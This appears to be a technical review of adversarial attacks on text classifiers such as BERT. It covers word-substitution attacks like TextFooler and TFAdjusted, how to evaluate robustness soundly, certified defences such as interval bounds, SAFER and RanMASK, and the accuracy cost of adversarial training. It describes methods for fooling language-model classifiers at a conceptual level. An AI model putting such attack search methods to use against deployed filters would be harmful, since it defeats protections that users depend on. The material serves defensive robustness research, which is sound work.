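A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 80% has 18% accuracy under attack. If readers accept three quarters of the successful texts as valid, the corrected accuracy is 36%. This figure may overstate the classifier's robustness, because most attacks stop at the first text that changes the classifier's prediction, and a longer search might have found a valid text where readers rejected the first.

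If adversarial training halves the attack's success rate to 40%, accuracy appears to rise from 18% to 54%, a gain of 36 points. With the same correction, accuracy rises from 36% to 63%, a gain of 27 points.

Adversarial training may also change the share of attack texts that are valid. On IMDB, TextFooler had to replace about twice as many words to fool Meng and colleagues' adversarially trained BERT as to fool the ordinary one. Its remaining successes may therefore be less faithful to the originals, and the training may have helped more than was measured. On the other hand, if an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling" and the classifier still answers "positive", it is counted as resisting the attack, though it may have missed a real change in meaning.

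### Attacks under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues also built a stricter attack, TFAdjusted. It searches the same way as TextFooler but requires closer synonyms and sentences more similar to the original, and it rejects replacements that introduce grammatical errors. They used human ratings to set the limits. Readers found that TFAdjusted preserved meaning better than TextFooler, and they noticed its changes less often.

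Under stricter limits, the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. If ordinary BERT has 90% clean accuracy, a 20% success rate reduces its accuracy to 72%, so a defence could recover at most 18 points. Gains of 30 or 40 points are possible only under looser limits, where many of the texts that fool the model may no longer fit their original labels.

The low success rate doesn't hold for every task. In tests by Chai and colleagues on rumour tweets, TFAdjusted overturned 58.3% of ordinary BERT's correct answers. TFAdjusted also uses TextFooler's search, and a better search may find errors that it misses. When Morris and colleagues compared search methods under the same constraints, the genetic attack's search succeeded more often than TextFooler's.

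Some of the remaining examples are clearly valid. In one, a reviewer advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The advice is just as negative as before, so this is a real error. Stricter limits reduce the number of known errors but don't eliminate them.

### What a sound evaluation must include

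A sound evaluation generates new adversarial examples against the finished classifier, since old ones are much easier to withstand. It also gives the attacker usable confidence scores. Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating the classifier in every test, at least with the simple method. For ensembles, the attacker should receive averaged logits, and for defences that add noise, the attacker should be able to repeat queries and average the answers. A hard-label attack is a useful addition because distorted confidence scores don't affect it.

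Adversarial examples made against an ordinary classifier can show that an attack's search is failing on a defended one. When Raina and colleagues attacked DDi-AT directly with PWWS, it kept 61.1% accuracy, but it kept only 50.0% on PWWS examples made for the ordinary classifier. A direct attack should normally lower accuracy more than transferred examples do, so this result is a warning sign. Transferred examples still can't replace a recalibrated attack, which lowered accuracy to 23.1%.

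A defended classifier should be compared with an ordinary one that faced the same attack in the same experiment. Hoang and colleagues followed the rules that Li, Xu and colleagues had set for AG News, yet ordinary BERT kept 36.8% accuracy under TextFooler in their tests, compared with 19.1% in the earlier ones. This difference of almost 18 points is larger than the gain from FreeLB in either study. Comparing a FreeLB model from one paper with ordinary BERT from the other could therefore make FreeLB look harmful or much more effective than it was.

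Both classifiers should also train for the same length of time. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, extending ordinary training from five to ten epochs left accuracy under TextFooler at 18.8%, so the extra training alone did not help. A defence that needs its own synonym set should not use the attacker's. The comparison also needs several training runs, because some differences between defences are smaller than the variation between runs.

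Finally, people should check the texts that fooled each classifier. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a proposal for evaluating adversarial examples, notes that its automatic measures don't test whether a review keeps its sentiment. Its study uses equal numbers of texts whose predicted label changed from positive to negative and from negative to positive. Crowd workers must first answer at least eight of ten control questions correctly, and every later page contains another control question. Readers should also judge unaltered texts, since they disagree with some of the original labels on those too.

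The limits on the changes an attack can make should match its likely use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a plagiarist, whose altered paper must still be grammatical. People who share illegal documents may not care if the text has obviously been altered, as long as the meaning survives. An evaluation should therefore state whether altered texts must keep their meaning, be grammatical and avoid looking suspicious, and it should report success rates under both loose and strict limits.

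## Can training guarantee correct answers under every allowed substitution?

Certified training can guarantee correct answers for many texts, but only for a set of substitutions, or a number of changed words, that the defender chose in advance.

No attack can provide such a guarantee, because the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound, a number that the loss can't exceed on any allowed version, and trains the classifier to reduce it. If the bound is low enough that the correct label must keep the highest score, no allowed substitution can change the answer, and the text has a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. The share of texts on which the classifier is right about every allowed version, its true robust accuracy, lies between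 two measurable figures:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) could measure the middle figure directly on short film-review sentences by testing every version. They trained small convolutional networks and allowed up to three changes per sentence, either synonyms or typos that hit a neighbouring key. A sentence had at most 5,136 versions with synonyms and 1.4 million with typos. The table compares accuracy under HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, with accuracy under the exhaustive search.

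| Training | Typos: clean | Typos: HotFlip | Typos: every version | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: HotFlip | Synonyms: every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial training with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Certified training | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

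Against typos, adversarial training looked slightly better than certified training when tested with HotFlip, but not after the exhaustive search, which found errors that HotFlip had missed on about half the sentences. With synonyms, HotFlip's results were much closer to those of the exhaustive search, and adversarial training came within two points of certified training.

### Interval bound propagation

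Huang and colleagues certified their networks with interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) also adapted it to text. The method replaces each number in the network with an interval that contains every value the number can take, and calculates these intervals layer by layer.

Suppose that a network represents each word by two numbers, a and b, and scores a one-word review as 2a − b, where a score above zero means "positive". Across the word and its substitutes, a ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 and b from 0.1 to 0.5. The score is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible:

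2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

The lowest possible score, 0.3, is above zero, so the positive label is certified for every substitute without testing any of them. The highest possible score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so the next layer receives the interval from 0.3 to 1.7. Recurrent networks also require multiplying two intervals. Each endpoint of one is multiplied by each endpoint of the other, and the smallest and largest of the four products become the endpoints of the new interval.

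The intervals for a and b form a box, and most points in the box match no word. If the word and its substitutes are at (0.4, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.5), their scores are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3. The lower bound of 0.3 comes from the corner (0.4, 0.5), where there is no word. The bound can be too low but never too high, so it may fail to certify a prediction that no allowed substitution can change. This would happen here if the positive label required a score above 0.5, because all three words score above that threshold but the bound is below it.

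The bound also loosens with depth, because the calculation treats the numbers in a layer as independent. Suppose two units in the next layer both copy the score, and the layer after that subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero, but the calculated interval runs from 0.3 − 1.7 = −1.4 to 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Later layers take this interval as input and can widen it further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable result on BERT and attributes this to exponential growth of the bounds with depth.

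Training on the bounds makes them much tighter. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss,

where κ is between 0 and 1. They start with boxes of zero size and enlarge them gradually, since training with full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. They also train a layer that transforms the word vectors before the boxes are drawn, so that a word and its substitutes fit into a tighter box. Without this arrangement, certified accuracy on their development reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

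In Jia and colleagues' method, every word can change at once. Huang and colleagues allow only a few changes, so they need a smaller region than the box. For up to three changes, they take every version with a single change and triple its distance from the original. The region between these points and the original contains every version with three changes. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the shifts that three replacements cause, then

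d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = ⅓(3d₁) + ⅓(3d₂) + ⅓(3d₃),

which is an average of three of the tripled points.

### Certified training compared with augmentation

Jia and colleagues compared ordinary training, training augmented with four random versions of each text, and certified training. Each word had at most eight substitutes, taken from counter-fitted embeddings. The table gives accuracy under the genetic attack and certified accuracy. The SNLI network adds up word vectors, and the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair.

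| Training | IMDB, convolutional: attacked | IMDB, convolutional: certified | IMDB, recurrent: attacked | IMDB, recurrent: certified | SNLI: attacked | SNLI: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the convolutional network with certified training, true robust accuracy on the IMDB sample lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a stronger search over the same substitutes could lower the upper figure by at most 0.8 points. For the augmented network, true robust accuracy could be between 0.3% and 35.2%, because the bounds are very loose for networks that were not trained with them. Clean accuracy on IMDB was 89% after ordinary training and 81% after certified training, compared with 83% and 79% on SNLI.

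Certified training nearly eliminated the errors that required many replacements. The genetic attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. The remaining errors were mostly on reviews where the network was unsure before the attack. It had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these errors, compared with 87% of the errors after training with data augmentation.

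Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. Each training epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

Giving a word and all its substitutes the same embedding would guarantee identical answers without computing any bounds. But substitutes can have substitutes of their own, so whole chains of words would have to share one embedding. Jia and colleagues found that this would happen to 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

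Earlier experiments left out adversarial training because searching for attacks at every training step would have been too slow. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* tests two faster methods, ASCC and ATFL. For a convolutional network on IMDB, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 75.9% with certified training using interval bounds, 74.0% with ASCC and 63.6% with ATFL. For a recurrent network, it was 67.5% with interval bounds, 74.2% with ASCC and 72.2% with ATFL. Adversarial training can therefore match or beat certified training under an attack, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is correct on substitutions the attack didn't try.

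### Smoothing with random synonyms

Randomised smoothing, the method behind SAFER and RanMASK, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. It doesn't require analysing the network's internal calculations, so it also works with BERT. The proof shows that an attacker can change only a limited number of the votes.

SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, introduced, replaces every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. Suppose that an attacker changes "film" to "movie", and that 98 of the 100 words in their two sets are the same. A random draw for "movie" then differs in its distribution from a draw for "film" only 2% of the time. If qᵢ is the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its synonyms, the attacker can affect at most a share

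s = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

of the votes by changing n words. The leading label could lose this share and the runner-up could gain it, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2s.

With five replaceable words and overlaps of 0.98, s is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.10. A vote of 80% to 20% has a lead of 0.60, well above the required 0.19. With 50 such words, s is 0.64, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. SAFER can still work on long reviews because many overlaps are equal to 1. It groups words that are linked by chains of synonyms, and if a group has fewer than 100 words, every member uses the whole group as its set. Swapping one member for another therefore does not change the votes' probabilities.

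A convolutional network with SAFER had 81.2% certified accuracy on IMDB, compared with 79.7% for Jia and colleagues' method in the same test. BERT reached 87.4%. On a set of Amazon reviews, the convolutional network reached only 24.9%, but this was still better than the 14.0% from interval bounds. Certified accuracy on IMDB fell to 65.6% when each set had 20 words instead of 100. It fell to 65.1% with 1,000 words per set, mainly because so much random replacement made the classifier less accurate on ordinary reviews.

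### Smoothing by masking words

RanMASK needs no synonym set. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide a fixed share of the words at random in each copy and train the classifier on texts with hidden words. An altered word can influence a vote only if it stays visible. For a text of h words with k visible and d altered, at least one altered word is visible in a share

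Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

of the copies, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The label is certified if

p − βΔ > 0.5.

Here p is the share of the original text's copies that receive the label, and β is that share among only the copies that show at least one of the d positions.

For a 40-word news item with 36 words hidden and five altered, Δ = 1 − 52,360 / 91,390, or 0.427. If p and β are both 0.9, the left side is 0.9 − 0.384 = 0.516, and the label is certified. An earlier bound for images omits β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. The left side would then be 0.473, and the label would not be certified.

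Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in AG News against any change to five words, and more than half in SST-2 against any change to two. The replacements can be synonyms, unrelated words or misspellings. According to *MaskPure* (2024), the AG News result requires hiding 90% of the words, and the classifier still labels 91.1% of ordinary texts correctly.

No classifier, however accurate, can be certified against seven altered words in the 40-word example, because at least one of them would be visible in 55% of the copies, enough to decide the vote. *MaskPure* lists a certificate for one altered word with only 40% of the words hidden. That figure is doubtful for the same reason, since a single altered word would then be visible in 60% of the copies.

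#### The cost of each answer

Smoothing moves much of the computation from training to use. A classifier that votes over 1,000 copies runs 1,000 times for every text, whereas interval bounds need two passes. Using fewer copies weakens the certificate, because p is unknown and the proof must use a cautious estimate. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.883 with 95% confidence. In the example above, that gives 0.883 − 0.384 = 0.499, just below the threshold. With 9,000 of 10,000 copies, the estimate rises to 0.895 and the label is certified. The guarantee is statistical, and the defender chooses its small chance of error.

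RanMASK also assumes that the attacker doesn't change the number of words. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words at random instead of masking them, so its proof also covers insertions and deletions. It reports better certificates than RanMASK on four of five datasets and runs about three times as fast.

### Growth bound matrices

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* proposes a way to limit how strongly a network reacts to its inputs. Its growth bound matrix M contains, for every output Fᵢ and input number xⱼ, a limit on the slope:

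|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every possible input x.

If the inputs shift by δ, output i can change by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. For the score 2a − b, the limits are 2 and 1. The score is 1.0 at the centre of the earlier box, and from there a can move by up to 0.25 and b by up to 0.2. So the score can change by at most 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.7, which gives the same interval as before, from 0.3 to 1.7.

Training adds the sum of the matrix entries to the loss. On IMDB, this reduced the sum from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network. Smaller slopes help only if the gap between the category scores shrinks by a smaller proportion, since halving both leaves every answer the same. Under the PWWS attack, the network's accuracy was 76.3%, about the same as with interval bounds, but its clean accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 81.7% for interval bounds. For a recurrent network, an epoch of training took 25 seconds,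 while interval bounds took almost five minutes.

The paper also claims 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points more than interval bound propagation. Both numbers match the recurrent network's results under a single attack, PSO. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so it can't serve as a certificate. Under another attack, PWWS, the same network's accuracy was only 76.8%. For recurrent networks, the matrix covers just one step of the calculation, while processing a review takes hundreds of steps.

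### Certificates for larger models

Recent work on large language models mostly uses smoothing because smoothing needs only the model's answers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this reason for using it. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) designed *CluCERT* to reduce the computation smoothing needs and to strengthen its certificates. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. CluCERT then makes many copies, replacing random words in each with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes the majority label the classifier gives to that group. Removing copies whose meaning has drifted should widen the leading label's majority, and a wider majority allows a larger certificate.

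The resulting guarantee is narrower than it may appear. CluCERT counts the certified number of words on the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text and might change which words the language model keeps. RanMASK removes all trace of an altered word by hiding it, whereas a synonym of that word may still carry the attacker's change into the copy. Finally, the bound on how far the votes can move applies to randomly drawn copies, not to the selection that remains after grouping.

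### Substitutions outside the proof

A certificate does not cover words missing from the synonym set. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that every certified defence in their comparison except RanMASK assumes the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. SAFER can therefore have 87.4% certified accuracy with BERT on IMDB and still have much lower accuracy under TextFooler in their tests, where the attacker used a different synonym set. Their tests also averaged the classifier's scores, while SAFER's proof applies to votes. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with unlisted words to future work.

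RanMASK allows any replacement word but limits the number of changes. A limit of five words is less than half the 13 that Li, Xu and colleagues let their attacks change in an average news item.

Enlarging the synonym set widens the guarantee, but it can also force the classifier to make mistakes. A certificate proves only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is still correct. If the set lists "unconvincing" as a substitute for "compelling", as an embedding table did in one of Ivgi and Berant's examples, a certified classifier has to give "a compelling film" and "an unconvincing film" the same label.

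## What does it cost in accuracy?

Adversarial training usually changes a classifier's accuracy on ordinary text by less than three percentage points. Methods that shift embeddings tend to raise it slightly, while methods that train on replaced words more often lower it. Because this accuracy is an average over all texts, it can stay almost the same while false alarms multiply or the classifier gets worse at detecting changes in meaning.

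### The theoretical case for a trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, and d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

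Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on this average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns the mean into −0.03y, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

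No classifier can combine the advantages of both. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

accuracy under the worst attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

With p at 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. More training data doesn't raise this limit, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

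In text, the choice between synonyms could act like the weak features. Suppose satisfied reviewers are slightly more likely than disappointed ones to write "film" instead of "movie". Many such habits together might predict the label well, but an attacker who swaps synonyms can reverse them, so a robust classifier has to ignore them. The loss of accuracy depends on how much these habits help predict the label once the meaning of the words is known. If the meaning is enough to classify almost every review, the loss could be close to zero.

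The proof therefore assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and robust, which may not be true for text. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people may be both on standard datasets, but reply that networks may still depend on fragile clues and would lose accuracy if training removed them. The proof also assumes that the attacker can shift every weak feature at once, whereas many tests on text allow changes to only 10% or 30% of the words.

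#### Two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under the worst attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary, changing the predicted label.

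In one example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches at regular intervals of ε. The attacker can move an input by up to ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every input is within ε of a switch. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so both errors are 50%.

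The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't by itself imply a trade-off, because training may reduce both parts. The example has a trade-off because the attacker can turn an input with one label into an input with the opposite label. With word replacement, this should happen only when an allowed replacement changes the correct label.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues also turned the split into a training method, TRADES, which minimises the average of

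φ(f(x)y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ).

Here f(x) is a score whose sign gives the predicted label, and φ is a loss that falls as its argument grows. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards giving the altered input x′ the same answer as the original. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, a very large λ leads to the perfect classifier, and a λ near zero leads to the one that always gives the same answer.

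### Clean accuracy in the 2021 comparison

Li, Xu and colleagues measured clean accuracy for all eleven defences in their comparison. InfoBERT is another method that perturbs embeddings.

| Training method | What it changes | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| PGD | Embeddings | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| FreeLB | Embeddings | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| TAVAT | Embeddings | 94.8% | 93.0% |
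| InfoBERT | Embeddings | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| FreeLB++ | Embeddings | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | Words | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| MixADA | Words, then blends | 94.3% | 91.9% |
| SAFER | Words, at random | 94.3% | 91.5% |
| DNE | Mixtures of synonyms | 93.9% | 90.4% |
| ASCC | Mixtures of synonyms | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| RanMASK | Hides words | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The five methods that perturb embeddings raised accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, while the five that use replacement words lowered it in all ten. Many of these differences are only a few tenths of a point and could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. ASCC had the largest losses, 2.2 points on AG News and 4.3 on IMDB.

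On AG News, FreeLB++ reduced both natural and boundary error. Ordinary BERT had a natural error of 5.5%, and TextFooler raised its total error to 80.9%, so its boundary error was at least 75.4%. With FreeLB++, the natural error was 4.9% and the boundary error was at least 43.6%. The boundary figures are lower limits because TextFooler may miss some errors.

A single method does lose clean accuracy when it becomes more protective. SAFER, DNE and ASCC resisted TextFooler much better when they trained on the attacker's own synonyms, but their clean accuracy on AG News was lower by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 points. RanMASK protected better when it hid 90% of the words instead of 5%, but its clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.7%.

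The number of gradient steps has a similar effect. With FreeLB++ on AG News, increasing the number of steps to five improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Beyond five, clean accuracy fell while accuracy under attack rose to its peak at 30 steps. Even at 30 steps, clean accuracy was still 0.6 points higher than ordinary BERT's.

Fast adversarial training, the embedding method from 2025, also had little effect on clean accuracy.

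### Replacements that change the label

The experiments with A2T suggest why training on replaced words can lower accuracy. Yoo and Qi tested each classifier on the dataset it was trained on and on a second one from a different source, such as Yelp for a classifier trained on IMDB. The table gives BERT's accuracy after ordinary training, A2T and A2T-MLM. A2T chooses replacements using word embeddings, while A2T-MLM takes them from a masked language model.

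| Training data | Same dataset: ordinary | Same dataset: A2T | Same dataset: A2T-MLM | Other dataset: ordinary | Other dataset: A2T | Other dataset: A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.67% |
| One-line reviews | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% | 90.60% | 88.45% | 85.32% |
| Yelp | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% | 88.31% | 89.24% | 85.01% |
| SNLI | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% | 73.34% | 73.79% | 70.93% |

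A2T changed accuracy by about half a point at most on test texts from the same dataset as the training texts. The gain on IMDB was 130 more reviews classified correctly out of 25,000, but the gain on one-line reviews was only two sentences out of 1,000. A2T-MLM lowered accuracy on every dataset, with both BERT and RoBERTa. The losses were larger on texts from another source, reaching 5.3 points for the BERT classifier trained on one-line reviews.

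The drop in accuracy probably comes, as Yoo and Qi suspect, from altered texts that keep their old label even though a replacement has reversed their meaning. If training adds 4,000 altered reviews to 20,000 originals, and a quarter of the altered ones have had their meaning reversed, about 4% of all the labels are wrong.

The losses fit this explanation. They were largest on SNLI, where a single word often determines whether one sentence follows from another. BERT lost 2.4 points there and RoBERTa lost 3.0. On the long reviews of IMDB, where one word seldom determines whether the review is positive or negative, BERT lost 0.9 points and RoBERTa lost 0.6.

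The search for harmful replacements probably adds to the loss of accuracy. It keeps the replacements that change the classifier's answer, and these are more likely than random ones to change the correct answer too. SSMBA, which uses a masked language model without such a search, left BERT's accuracy on SNLI at 90.23%, almost the same as after ordinary training.

Replacements that change a text's correct label can also distort comparisons between models. On all four datasets, ordinary RoBERTa resisted A2T better than ordinary BERT but was more vulnerable to A2T-MLM. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa interprets the altered texts better. When a replacement reverses the meaning, RoBERTa correctly changes its answer, and the test counts this as a successful attack. BERT may miss the change, keep its original answer and so appear robust.

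The amount of training data may also matter. In experiments with images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training data was scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when data was plentiful. With little data, the altered images help the network learn which differences to ignore. A2T followed the same pattern on text, raising the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on the three datasets with 8,500 to 30,000 training texts and lowering it on SNLI, which has 550,000. But the tasks also differ, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

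### Replacing words or shifting embeddings

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two approaches directly. They trained BERT on IMDB and on one-line film reviews, tested each classifier on its own dataset and on Yelp, and attacked it with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO.

A2T, A2T-MLM and training on BERT-Attack replace words. PGD and local distribution smoothness (LDS) shift embeddings, and LDS penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and the shifted embeddings. SSMBA and back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, add new versions of the texts without attacking the classifier. The last two columns give the average success rate of the four attacks.

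| Training method | IMDB | Yelp, after IMDB | One-line reviews | Yelp, after one-line reviews | Attack success: IMDB | Attack success: one-line reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| SSMBA | 93.5% | 91.2% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 61.0% | 60.3% |
| Back-translation | 93.4% | 91.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| A2T | 92.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
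| A2T-MLM | 92.7% | 89.2% | 83.9% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 92.6% | 90.0% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
| LDS | 93.2% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| PGD | 93.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 88.2% | 66.2% | 60.5% |

The three word-replacement methods lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points on the classifier's own dataset and by 1.2 to 6.7 points on Yelp. PGD raised all four accuracies by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Miyato and colleagues had reported such a gain for a recurrent network in 2016, and the FreeLB paper reported one for BERT in 2019, though Altinisik and colleagues describe theirs as a new finding for language models.

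A2T raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB by 0.5 points in Yoo and Qi's original paper but lowered it by 0.9 points in tests by Altinisik and colleagues, who say they used the original settings. It is therefore uncertain whether A2T improves clean accuracy.

Altinisik and colleagues also attribute the losses to word replacements that change a text's meaning so that its original label no longer fits. Their results only partly support this. If masked language models produce more wrong labels than embedding tables, A2T-MLM should have lost more accuracy than A2T. It did on Yelp, but on the classifiers' own datasets it lost slightly less.

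LDS raised only two of the four accuracies, and neither embedding method gave much protection. On IMDB, both made the classifier easier to attack on average, and TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% to 94.7% with PGD and 91.5% with LDS. The perturbations were probably too small for PGD's higher accuracy and weaker robustness to show a trade-off. Altinisik and colleagues limited them to a length of 0.003, less than a third of the tightest limit that Li, Xu and colleagues had tried, and even that limit gave hardly any protection under TextFooler.

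Back-translation also does not fit a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It had the lowest average attack success rate on IMDB, while accuracy barely changed there and improved slightly on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on attacks in the input text gives better robustness than augmentation without attacks, which holds for SSMBA but not for back-translation on IMDB. They suggest, as a possible reason, that long reviews are easier to translate into good and varied new versions.

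#### Why shifting embeddings might help

To compare PGD and LDS, Altinisik and colleagues use a model with one parameter, θ, which predicts y as θx. Ordinary least squares gives θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². If training also penalises how much the prediction changes when x shifts by a fixed amount δ, as in LDS, the solution becomes

θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σ(xᵢ² + δ²),

which is always closer to zero. Suppose that the true slope is 0.5, x averages 0, x² averages 1 and δ is 0.5. Without noise, ordinary training finds a slope of 0.5, while the penalty gives 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40. Training on shifted inputs with their original labels, as in PGD, gives 1 / 2.25 = 0.44. Both methods make the model respond too weakly to its input, but PGD does so less. This fits PGD's higher accuracy in the table, though it can't explain why PGD also did better than ordinary training.

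To explain the gain in accuracy, the researchers fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, found the neurons most closely linked to each part of speech, and checked whether the words that activated those neurons most were of the right kind. For adjectives, 13% of the words were after ordinary training and 60% were after PGD. They conclude that shifting embeddings produces more specialised neurons. But each share is based on at most 18 words, and some shares fell. For past-tense verbs, the share went from five out of five to none. The classifiers in this analysis also did a different task from the ones that had gained accuracy, so the reason for the gain remains unclear.

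### What a small loss can hide

Even a small drop in accuracy can be serious if most of the new errors are the more harmful kind. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, the 2026 study of text-message filters, tested BERT before and after adversarial training on all nine kinds of edit. The test used 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, all unaltered.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
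|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.33% | 98.93% |
| Share of spam caught | 98.94% | 98.66% |
| Share of legitimate messages flagged as spam | 0.30% | 0.82% |

Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but the filter flagged 41 legitimate messages as spam, up from 15. The researchers call the increases in both kinds of error marginal. They also point out that false alarms matter more than missed spam, because the recipient may lose a message they were expecting.

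The effect is larger in practice because spam makes up much less than half of real messages. The share of flagged messages that are legitimate is

false alarms / flagged = F(1 − π) / [Tπ + F(1 − π)],

where π is the share of spam among all messages, T is the share of spam that the filter catches, and F is the share of legitimate messages that it flags.

Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 messages are spam. The ordinary filter catches 0.9894 × 5,000 = 4,947 spam messages and flags 0.0030 × 95,000 = 285 legitimate ones, so 285 of its 5,232 flagged messages, or 5.4%, are false alarms. The adversarially trained filter catches 4,933 spam messages and flags 779 legitimate ones, so 779 of its 5,712 flagged messages, or 13.6%, are false alarms.

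The same calculation for other shares of spam gives:

| Share of spam among all messages | False alarms among flagged messages: ordinary training | False alarms among flagged messages: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 13.6% |

The real share of spam is uncertain. The researchers cite a 2012 collection in which 13.4% of messages were spam, and a recent estimate of up to 35% worldwide. They call the decline in the trained filter's precision graceful, but they calculate it only for that filter. A comparison with the ordinary filter shows that adversarial training more than doubled the share of false alarms at every realistic level of spam.

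Part of the increase may come from the training set. The researchers added altered spam but no altered legitimate messages, so the filter may have learned to treat misspellings and odd characters as signs of spam. The added examples also raised the proportion of spam in training, which could make the filter more likely to flag any message. Adding altered legitimate messages might reduce both effects, but the researchers didn't test this.

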